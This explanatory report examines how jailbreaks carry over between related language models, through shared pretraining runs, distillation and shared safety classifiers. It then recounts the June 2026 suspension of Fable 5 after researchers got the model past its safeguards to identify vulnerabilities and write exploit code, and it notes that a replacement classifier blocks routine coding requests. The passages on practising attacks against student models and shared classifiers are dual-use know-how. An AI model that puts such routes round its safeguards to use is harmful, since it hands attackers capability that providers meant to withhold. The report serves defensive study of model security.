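The shared seed appears to explain little of why models from one run are so alike. The researchers pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, beginning with exactly the same weights. The reruns correlated with the original and with each other at an average of only 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe than to the 0.985 for a shared run. Graphics chips do not always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences appeared in the weights at the first training step and then grew. By the end of training, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a model with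 a different seed.

A developer that repeats its own training as exactly as possible still gets a model with partly different weaknesses. The twins are alike because they both started from the same finished set of weights, and repeating the training does not reproduce those weights.

The attack template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of model pairs after a reshuffle of the safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. A provider that retrains a model from scratch on the same data therefore can't assume that the most effective attack in its old safety tests is still the most effective. The 27% figure overstates the change, though, because a template can rank first by a tiny lead. When one template led another by more than 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a model from another pretraining run only 8.9% of the time.

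The profile can also be used to identify a model's training run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference, then matched each run's other model to the reference with the most similar profile. They found the right run all 75 times. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still found it 98% of the time on average, whereas a random guess would be right once in 75. The data recipe was much harder to identify. Even with all the prompts, they matched models from unseen runs to the right recipe only 24 times out of 50.

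Models from separate runs differ partly in how strongly a given prompt triggers refusal. In models like these, the tendency to refuse a prompt shows up largely as activity along one direction in the network's internal state. The researchers measured this activity for each prompt in a model from one run and imposed the same values on a model from another run. Models from separate runs are less similar than twins, and matching this one number per prompt closed about 49% of that gap, with the rest still unexplained.

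### Strong attacks usually work without kinship

Attacks found on a model from one run can still work on a model from another. Chang and colleagues took the 322 prompts that broke one model most often, a tenth of the total, and measured how often they broke its partner. They chose the prompts using half of the first model's answers and scored the model on the other half, so that lucky draws would not inflate its result. On a partner from another run on the same data, the prompts worked about 93% as often as on the first model. When the training data also differed, they worked about 92% as often.

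If the models trained on different data are treated as unrelated, shared lineage raises an attack's success by 99.4 − 91.9 = 7.5 percentage points, where 100% is its success on the first model. An attacker who could practise only on an unrelated model would keep more than nine-tenths of the benefit of practising on a related one. On these figures, withdrawing a cheap related model from sale would do little to prevent attacks if other models of similar quality were still available.

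The high transfer is compatible with the lower correlation because the correlation covers every prompt, including many that break one model fairly often and another less often. An attacker can ignore those and use the strongest prompts, which tend to be strong against all the models. Only about 0.2% of prompts broke one model at least 90% of the time and a model from another training run on the same data at most 10% of the time.

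A shared lineage matters more to an attacker who gets only one attempt. Of the prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten, 75.0% broke its twin that often, compared with 58.7% for a model trained on different data, a gap of about 16 points. If results were independent, an attacker with three such prompts would have about a 98% chance that at least one was reliable on the twin and about a 93% chance on the other model, which narrows the gap to about 5 points. Results for similar prompts are probably not independent, so in practice the gap would shrink more slowly. A provider that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests limits the number of attempts, which makes practice on a closely related model more valuable.

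The 7.5 points probably underestimate the effect of kinship, because even the models trained on different data are related. All 150 have the same tokenizer, architecture and safety training, and many of the data recipes draw on the same sources. One recipe differs much more from the rest because it keeps only the 3% of documents ranked highest by a filter for educational text. When a model from this recipe was paired with one from another recipe, their profiles correlated at 0.647, and the strongest prompts worked 82.3% as often on the second model as on the first. Against that baseline, the effect of kinship would be about 17 points.

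OLMo 2 1B, a separate model from the research institute Ai2, went through nearly the same kind of post-training as the 150 models, but its profile correlated with theirs at only 0.636 on average. The study does not report how well the strongest prompts carried over to it. A commercial model from another company would also differ in its safety training, so the true baseline could be even lower.

### Different safety training can hide a shared run

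In the main comparison, the twin models had the same safety training in a different order. Commercial sibling models, such as Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, often differ more.

Chang and colleagues tested a milder change, in which they replaced only the safety examples in the first stage of post-training, about an eighth of that stage's data, with the same number from other public datasets. The profiles of two models from the same run, one trained on each set of safety examples, correlated at only 0.558, far below the 0.811 for separate runs with the same safety training. Changing the safety data therefore altered the profile more than repeating all of pretraining did.

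The shared run still had some effect. Models that differed in both run and safety data correlated at 0.470, or 0.088 lower. But the fingerprint was much weaker, and fifty prompts now identified the right run only 14% of the time. All 3,211 usable prompts identified the right run for each of the 12 models tested, but in the closest case it beat the next candidate by only 0.001. An outsider checking whether two commercial products share a run would therefore need many prompts and might still get a misleading answer.

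A sibling with new safety data may still be useful for practice. The drop came almost entirely from the WildJailbreak prompts, whose training examples were part of the original safety data. On the human-written attack templates, models from the same run but with different safety data still correlated at 0.821, compared with 0.773 for models from separate runs with the same safety data. Someone who relies on well-known templates might therefore benefit more from a shared run than from shared safety training. It is hard to predict where a pair like Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber would fall, because the researchers tried only one alternative set of safety data, mostly on a single pretraining recipe.

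### Attacks that a program optimises

In the twin study, the researchers tried the same prompts on every model. Other attacks use strings or images that a program adjusts, step by step, to break a particular model, and these attacks work much less reliably on other models.

Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), tested such strings, called adversarial triggers, on 13 open-weight models. They measured how much a trigger raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered. Triggers for either Llama 2 7B-Chat or its larger sibling, Llama 2 13B-Chat, failed on the other. Meta developed both models, and they use the same tokenizer. But because they differ in size, they can't have started from the same finished set of weights, so they are closer to the twin study's separate runs than to its twins.

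The Llama result is limited evidence about whether related models share weaknesses, because the attack barely worked on the larger model. Triggers that the researchers optimised directly on the 13B model raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points, or one of the 25 test requests, so there was little success to transfer.

In these tests, the method of safety training mattered more than the model family. Triggers made on the chat model Vicuna had some success on Guanaco-7B, Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala all build on Meta's Llama models, but MosaicML pretrained MPT separately, so the triggers could transfer without a shared training run, though distillation can also make separately trained models alike. The same triggers had almost no effect on the six Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models. Developers had trained those six with preference optimisation,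 which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, while the more vulnerable models had only learned to imitate example answers.

Preference optimisation does not guarantee resistance, though. Chang and colleagues used it on all their models, and the models still broke easily. One likely reason is that few of the preference comparisons concerned safety. About 4% reused a prompt from the safety examples word for word, and none came from a source labelled as safety data.

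The evidence against transfer is even clearer for image attacks. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) studied more than 40 open models that take both images and text. They used a program to adjust an image until it got a model to answer harmful questions. This worked on every model they attacked, but the images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a language model or vision component with the attacked model.

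The researchers then tested whether attacks transfer between near-copies. They took four models with the same components and starting weights, and trained three of them on extra data. An image made to attack the first model raised the others' score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. With the same image, the first model scored about 87.5%.

Further training weakened the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues made an attack image for a model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of that model. By the third pass, the score had fallen to about 40%, not much above the 30% without an attack. They found no transfer between two models that began with identical parts but went through different sequences of training stages.

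Attacks optimised against several near-copies transferred much better than attacks optimised against one. When the researchers optimised an image against eight near-copies at once, it broke most of the target models almost as well as a direct attack would have. The exception was again the model with different training stages. A provider that releases many versions of one model may therefore face a larger risk than the similarity of any single version suggests.

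For text models, *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks developed on a public base model transfer better to models fine-tuned from it than attacks developed on unrelated models do.

### Why the results differ

The type of attack probably explains much of the disagreement. Jailbreak templates written by people usually rely on something many models share, such as a readiness to follow instructions. A program that optimises an attack can exploit any peculiarity of the target model's weights, even one that other models lack.

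Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that this problem is worse for images because there are so many possible images. A trigger of 20 tokens can take about 10^100 different forms, compared with about 10^2,000,000 for one of their images. A program searching that many images could easily find one that works on one model, or on eight, for reasons that don't apply to any others. This can't be the whole explanation, because the text triggers had far fewer possible forms and still often failed to transfer.

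Size may also matter. In the twin study, both models in a pair were always the same size, unlike the two Llama 2 siblings. Chang and colleagues also compared models of three sizes with OLMo 2 1B. Their 1-billion-parameter models on the main recipe correlated with it at 0.672, those with 300 million parameters at 0.438, and those with 150 million at 0.318. This suggests that practicing attacks on a much smaller sibling is less useful than practicing on one of equal size. The evidence is weak, though, because the smallest models failed on most prompts, which left less variation to compare.

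"Related" also means different things in these studies. Twins start their safety training from identical complete models. Two vision-language models may share only one component, and the image reaches it through other parts that differ between the models. The Llama 2 siblings share a family name and a tokenizer but have separate weights. Unsurprisingly, starting from identical complete models had the largest effect.

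### What carries over to commercial models

The models in the twin study are small and have weak safeguards. Those trained with the main recipe answered between 22% and 30% of plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak, according to the automated judge. When models break this easily, many attacks will work on almost any of them, which raises the baseline for unrelated models. On a well-defended model, the few attacks that still succeed might depend more on its particular weights, so shared lineage might matter more. Experiments on models with a billion parameters can't settle whether it does.

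The judge also counted too many successes. Chang and colleagues lowered its estimate of average vulnerability on jailbreak prompts from 0.528 to 0.278 after checking it against human labels. The advantage of a shared run also appeared when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand, so the judge's errors don't fully explain it. With those labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for twins than for separate runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The 93% figure for the strongest prompts has not been checked in this way, and true transfer could be lower if the judge made the same mistakes on every model.

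Finally, the study tested models without safety classifiers. An attack on a product like Fable 5 has to get past the classifiers as well as the model's own refusals. If a provider uses similar classifiers for several products, a way around them might work on all of those products, even if the underlying models are unrelated.

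## Does distillation make attacks carry over, and do they reach deployed services?

Unlike the models in Chang and colleagues' twin study, a student and its teacher may be related only through the teacher's answers. If learning from those answers also makes the student vulnerable to the same attacks, an outsider could train their own relative of a closed model to practise on, without waiting for the provider to release one.

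### The Vicuna conjecture

In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues wrote a program to search for text strings that made open-weight models, including Vicuna, comply with harmful requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, they reported that the strings also worked on commercial chatbots, most often on OpenAI's GPT models. They suggested this might be because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which in effect made GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, Vicuna's teacher.

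But GPT-3.5 may have been easier to break than its competitors. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to develop attacks on two practice models that differ only in whether they were trained on the target's outputs, then test both sets of attacks on that target.

The attack is now mostly of historical interest. Meade and colleagues found that such strings carried over poorly even between open models. Angell (2026), a researcher at New York University, said in a February talk that the strings no longer work well on most models. But the conjecture about distillation doesn't depend on this kind of attack, and Angell's group has tested it more directly.

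### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, argue that jailbreaks carry over between models that represent text in similar ways internally. They tested 33 known types of jailbreak on 20 open-weight models. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). The researchers applied each type of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers per prompt from every model, about two million in all.

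An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. This is stricter than the twin study's test, which counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. A prompt's strength is its average score over ten answers, and its success is the highest of the ten. If one answer scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0, the strength is only 0.09 but the success is 0.9. For nearly one in five prompts, the lowest of the ten scores was 0 and the highest was 1, so a test with one answer per prompt would miss many successful attacks.

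To compare two models, the researchers used only harmless prompts:

1. They gave both models the same 10,000 everyday instructions.
2. For each instruction, they recorded the model's internal state at the last token, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. This state is a long list of numbers.
3. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest internal states, its nearest neighbours.
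4. They measured how far the two models' neighbours overlap:

similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in at least one

Here is an invented example with four prompts and one neighbour each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
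| Poem about the sea | Poem about bread | Poem about bread |
| Poem about bread | Poem about the sea | Bread recipe |

The models differ only on the last prompt, which model A groups by form and model B by subject. Of the five distinct links found in either model, three appear in both, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The measure compares only which prompts are close together, so the models can have different sizes and tokenizers. Calculating it requires access to their internal states, which outsiders don't have for a closed commercial model.

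The researchers rarely saw a similarity above 0.5, but a similarity of 0.5 means that two models share about 67 of every 100 neighbours, compared with about one if the neighbours were chosen at random.

Using harmless prompts keeps the models' refusals out of the measurement. Angell argued that this makes any link with jailbreaks more striking, since the measure contains no direct information about safety. An audience member objected that Llama before and after refusal training would have nearly the same internal states on such prompts but refuse very different things. Angell accepted that such counterexamples could exist. The twin study comes close to being one, since new safety data had a larger effect than a new pretraining run on which prompts broke a model.

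### Similar models tend to share weaknesses

Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. Their score is the probability that a prompt that broke the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that did not break it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which reduced the 380 scores among 20 models to 190.

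No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, but jailbreaks also carried over well between some models with low similarity. Angell described the correlation as loose. A provider could therefore take high similarity as a warning, but couldn't rule out transfer when similarity is low.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which may make it more relevant to commercial models. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The six models form 15 pairs, so a few closely related models could account for much of the pattern.

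This score also can't be used in the subtraction that defines the effect of kinship, because it measures how well the prompts are ranked, not how often they work. If a target breaks on only 1% of prompts, and those are the strongest on the practice model, the score would be close to 1 even though most attacks that worked on the practice model would fail on the target.

The type of jailbreak also matters. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks built around a persona carried over far more often than those that disguise a request with a cipher. They think persona jailbreaks, which are written in natural language, exploit something that many models represent in the same way, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* offers a related explanation for why Schaeffer and colleagues could not get image attacks to transfer.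 It proposes that text attacks carry over readily because models receive text in a common form, while each vision-language model translates images into its own internal form, so an image attack carries over only if the two models' internal states align. This would also help explain why some text jailbreaks carried over between models with low similarity.

Internal states also help predict which attacks carry over within one lineage. Tan and colleagues built a predictor that used only the internal states of Llama 2 7B-Chat, an open-weight model. It predicted which jailbreaks would work on a model fine-tuned from Llama 2 with around 75% accuracy or more, even though they built it without using the fine-tuned model. A company that builds a private product on a public model therefore exposes some of the product's weaknesses, even if it keeps its own training secret.

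### Training on harmless answers

Models in the same family were more similar on average than models from different families. They also tend to share training data, tokenizers and safety methods, any of which could make them vulnerable to the same attacks. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues used distillation to change it.

The researchers trained three student models, each on the answers of a larger teacher from another family: Qwen 2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B from Gemma 2 27B. Each student's training data combined its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions with 5,120 refusals the student itself had written, because further training on harmless answers alone tends to make a model stop refusing harmful requests. The researchers never sent the teachers a harmful request, so a provider that looked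 only for such requests would have found nothing suspicious.

Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. Between Gemma and Qwen 14B it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from 44. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12.

After distillation, jailbreaks carried over better from student to teacher in all three pairs. For the fixed set of known jailbreaks, Angell called the increase "a little bit marginal", though it was larger for the biggest pair. The researchers also used a program to optimise attacks against each student before and after distillation. For these attacks, the increase was again marginal for the smallest models, but Angell put it at almost 50% and then more as the models got bigger.

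These gains are relative, so their practical importance depends on the starting point. A 50% increase could mean going from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 60%. There were also only three pairs, and they differed in family as well as size, so it is hard to know whether size caused the larger gains.

Comparing the student before and after distillation comes close to using the unrelated baseline, because the student had no known link to the teacher before distillation. The two versions are the same size, have nearly the same capability and both have open weights, so most of the usual confounders are absent. However, any additional training might have changed the student in a way that helps attacks carry over, whoever had written the answers.

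In one case, a student became safer after distillation. Qwen 2.5 7B was very vulnerable to one well-known role-play jailbreak, with an average strength of almost 0.9. After training on harmless answers from Llama 3.1 8B, which resists that jailbreak, Qwen began to refuse it too. Somebody at the talk asked whether Qwen had learned this from Llama or whether it was a side effect of more training, and Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell. Training the same student on answers from a third model, and checking whether the student's attacks still worked better on the original target, would help to settle the question for vulnerabilities as well.

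Distillation can have large side effects. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes an attempt to make three open-weight models safer by training them on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. On a multilingual test, the jailbreak success rate rose for all three, by as much as 16.6 percentage points. Since the training examples were refusals, it seems unlikely that the models inherited this weakness from o1-mini's answers.

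Even so, the experiment supports the mechanism behind the Vicuna conjecture, which is that training on another model's ordinary answers can make a student a better practice target for attacks on that model. The role-play case suggests one way this could help an attacker. If the student refuses what its teacher refuses, the attacker can use it to discard attacks that would have failed on the teacher. It is unclear whether this happened with Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

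Angell and colleagues found that distillation between two sizes of Llama had almost no effect on their similarity. They suggest that models in the same family are already about as similar as their capacity allows, because developers often train the small version on the large one's answers or on the same data. If the same is true of commercial families, a provider's own cheaper model may already be as good for practising attacks as any model an outsider could make by distillation. Withdrawing it would then remove a convenient practice target, but a determined outsider could still train a substitute on the answers of any version they were allowed to use.

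### Do these attacks work on commercial models?

Angell and colleagues' experiment used open-weight teacher models with at most 27 billion parameters. For commercial models, outsiders can only count how often an attack works, and such counts are easy to misread because some models are much harder to break than others.

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares attack methods on three open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In the results below, every method attacked the listed model directly, so no attacks were transferred from another model. The requests come from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

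| Attack method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo, one message | 71% | 47% | 4% |
| PAIR, one message | 35% | 35% | 3% |
| Crescendo, a conversation | 64% | 23% | 11% |
| ActorAttack, a conversation | 35% | 30% | 41% |

Attacks can appear to stay within a model family when the model outside the family is simply harder to attack. If single-message attacks developed on a small Qwen model often worked on a large Qwen model but hardly ever on gpt-oss, the difference might have nothing to do with lineage, because gpt-oss resists most such attacks even when they target it directly. With ActorAttack, the attacks might instead work more often on gpt-oss than on the large Qwen model, since gpt-oss was the most vulnerable of the three.

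He and colleagues also report that their attack method carries over better than earlier conversational methods, to both open and closed models. This compares attack methods, whereas a test of lineage would keep the method the same and change the model the attacker practises on.

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a much wider range of targets, with 46 models from 13 families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. For the transfer test, they develop all their attacks on Qwen 2.5 14B and try them on the other models. They describe the transfer as "nontrivial".

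For a target such as Claude, this design measures how often attacks carry over between unrelated models, assuming that Qwen's developers did not train it on Claude's answers. It can't measure the effect of shared lineage on Claude, because none of the attacks came from a related model. A low success rate on Claude would reflect well on its defences but would not show whether attacks developed on a cheaper Claude model would defeat them more easily. The attacks also vary between targets, because Wu and colleagues convert each one into text separately for every target.

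A better test would use at least two practice models and two targets. Google's open Gemma models are a natural choice, since Google presents them as based on the research and technology behind Gemini. Using Qwen as the unrelated practice model and Claude as a second target, the effect of kinship would be:

(Gemma to Gemini − Qwen to Gemini) − (Gemma to Claude − Qwen to Claude)

In a hypothetical case, attacks developed on Gemma work on Gemini 30% of the time and on Claude 10% of the time, while attacks developed on Qwen work on Gemini 20% of the time and on Claude 8% of the time. The effect of shared lineage is (30 − 20) − (10 − 8) = 8 percentage points. Someone who tested only the Gemma attacks might attribute the whole 20-point gap between Gemini and Claude to shared lineage. Subtracting the Claude results corrects for the possibility that Gemma produces stronger attacks in general. But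 if attacks almost never worked on Claude, both of its rates would be close to zero and the subtraction would correct for little.

The baseline rate at which attacks carry over between unrelated models could also change over time. Angell and colleagues took their similarity measure from work on the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models trained in different ways are converging on the same internal representation of the world. If that is right, attacks developed on one model would work more often on others, even unrelated ones, and shared lineage would make less difference.

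### A classifier around the model

Even a perfect measurement of transfer between two models would not tell us how often an attack works on a commercial service with a safety classifier, such as Fable 5:

success on the service = share of attempts that pass the classifier × share of those that the model answers

Suppose attacks developed on a related model get an answer from the unprotected target 60% of the time, and attacks developed on an unrelated model do so 40% of the time. If a classifier lets through 5% of attempts in both cases, the success rates on the service are 3% and 2%, so the advantage of using a related model shrinks from 20 percentage points to 1.

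In practice, the classifier probably won't let the same share of attacks through in both cases. An attack that persuades a model well might be especially easy for a classifier to recognise. The model may also respond differently to the attacks that pass than it would to the blocked ones. Attacks from a related model could therefore succeed more often against the bare target but less often against the service.

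Fallback can also mislead outside testers, who may count an answer from Opus, the fallback model, as a successful attack on Fable. Transfer tests therefore need to record which model responded.

Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers because developers can audit and update them separately from the model. This is sensible, since a student trained on a model's harmless answers learns little about when a separate classifier will block a request. They also argue that distillation leaves safeguards in a model's weights open to attacks that stronger safety training cannot fix, which goes further than their evidence. Distillation made existing weaknesses easier to find and exploit from outside, but a model with fewer weaknesses would still give an attacker less to find.

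### When several tiers use the same classifier

This advantage holds only if attackers can't practise on the classifier. If a provider uses the same classifier for a cheap model and an expensive one, customers of the cheap model can see which requests get through. A request that passes with one model should usually pass with the other, because the classifier receives the same text both times.

The example can be extended to show how much this might matter. Assume that an attacker who has practised against the same classifier gets 90% of attempts past it, instead of 5%:

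| What the attacker practised on | Passes the classifier | Model answers | Works on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model, different classifier | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Related model, different classifier | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Unrelated model, same classifier | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Related model, same classifier | 90% | 60% | 54% |

With these invented numbers, sharing a classifier matters far more than sharing a lineage. A shared classifier also makes lineage matter again, raising the related model's advantage from 1 point to 18. A provider that assessed only the relationship between its models would miss most of the risk. Even if it replaced the cheap model with one from a different pretraining run, attackers could still practise effectively on the replacement.

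The 90% figure is probably too high for many real services. Providers can set the same classifier to be stricter on a more capable model, and Anthropic's classifiers already differ in breadth between Fable and Opus, so a request that passes the narrower one may fail against the broader one. Classifiers that also read the model's answer might pass a weak model's vague answer but block a stronger model's detailed answer to the same request.

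Some of the difference also depends on how a classifier works. A classifier that reads only text can be used with any model without changes. One that reads a model's internal states has to be fitted to that model, and a version fitted to another pretraining run might miss different attacks. The lineage of this second kind of classifier is therefore hard to separate from the model's.

When products share a classifier, the main risk is that the public gains a capability the developer promised to withhold. Sharing matters less for a closed tier such as Mythos 5, where users need approval for an account. Attackers are more likely to target the public version, Fable 5. An attacker who learned to get past Fable 5's cyber classifier by practising on a cheaper product would still have to overcome the model's own refusals, but would not need an account on the closed tier.

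Using one classifier for several tiers also helps the defender. The provider can learn early what people are trying from attacks on the cheap tier, and one fix protects every product. With separate classifiers, practicing on one tier helps an attacker less against another, but the provider may have to find and fix the same weakness several times.

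## What does a restriction protect when cheaper models can do part of the work?

An attacker who can get what they need from a cheap model has no reason to break into a restricted one. The value of a restriction therefore depends on what people can already do without the restricted model. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

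### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times about the release and heard no objection. On Thursday evening Amazon alerted administration officials to a report by its researchers. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

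Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the report in general terms. The Amazon researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those living in the United States or employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

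On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier. Anthropic reports that this classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Conflicting accounts

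Anthropic played down the bypass from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the suspension, described a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The statement did not mention the exploit demonstration, which appeared only in the fuller account on 30 June.

The government has given no comparable technical account. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused" (The Next Web, 2026). An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official judged Fable 5 by everything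 the underlying model could do, whereas Anthropic judged the bypass by what the researchers had obtained with it.

Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites unnamed sources who claimed the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

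Outside opinion is divided too. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in separate testing, had extended a jailbreak of Fable 5 until it sometimes let an AI agent take several malicious steps, which goes well beyond pointing out known flaws. It is unclear whether AISI's work influenced the order. Two weeks after the suspension, the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the vulnerability's severity as contested.

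### What the weaker models could do

Anthropic's main defence was that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also tested eight models on the one exploit demonstration, and all eight could produce it, including Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest line.

If the tests were sound, they are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that was unavailable elsewhere. But a task that every model can do doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the same technique would have worked on a harder task that Fable 5 could do and Haiku 4.5 could not.

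Such tasks exist. The clearest figures come from longer exercises in which a model has to carry out a whole attack in a simulated environment:

| Task | Fable 5 or a Mythos model | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit demonstration in Amazon's report | Fable 5 succeeded | All eight succeeded |
| CyScenarioBench, complete attack scenarios | Mythos 5: 36.7% | Opus 4.8: 16.6% |
| Cooling Tower, a simulated network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | All others: 0 of 10 |

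The last two rows are from the appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress. Ten attempts is a small sample, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations. On CyScenarioBench, the model underlying Fable 5 succeeded more than twice as often as Opus 4.8. A bypass that worked on tasks like these would have given an attacker a real advantage.

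Anthropic also had a strong interest in the outcome, since its best product was off the market while it ran the tests. It has not published how many attempts each model needed or how much of the code each one saw. A model that is shown the right fifty lines has a much easier job than one that must search an entire program. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about the safeguards, but it is Anthropic's account of the researchers' view and doesn't confirm the comparison with weaker models.

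Anthropic explains the bypass in terms of what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that few harmful ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets some of these probably harmless requests past the classifiers, but not requests for dangerous tasks. Anthropic considers Amazon's finding a minor jailbreak. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify that way, because exploit development is on Anthropic's list of high-risk work it expects Fable 5 to block.

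Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. For those flaws, the classifier mostly changed which model would answer. Its security value lies in stopping people from developing the technique into something that works on harder tasks.

### A restriction protects a difference

Anthropic's defence relies on a principle that applies to any restricted model:

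protected capability = what the restricted model can do − what outsiders can already do without it

The restricted model apparently had no advantage over cheaper models on the flaws in Amazon's report, so the restriction protected nothing there. Its advantage may be large on complete attack scenarios.

Five of the eight models in Anthropic's exploit test were its own. Withdrawing all five would not have stopped outsiders from producing the exploit demonstration, because two OpenAI models and Kimi K2.7 could produce it too. Nobody can recall the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people have already downloaded. A cheaper model from the same lineage reduces what a restriction protects only where it outperforms every unrelated model that outsiders can use.

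Anthropic has built this principle into its safeguards. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and considers it low-risk for the model to find the rest. This is sensible, since defenders need to find flaws to fix them, but what the classifier should block changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic therefore has to keep testing other companies' models.

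What outsiders can already do with available models depends on how often the models refuse, as well as how capable they are. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) gave models 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time. The rate was under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the two lowest. The figures don't measure whether the answers were useful.

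A rival's model can also become available to attackers if its safeguards are cheap to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, whereas jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. If one of the weakly protected models is as capable as Fable 5 at some dangerous task, Fable 5's stronger safeguards do little to stop attackers from getting help with that task.

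### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed way to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic then drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up such experts.
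2. Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It is highest for one that is already public and lowest for one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential.

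The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

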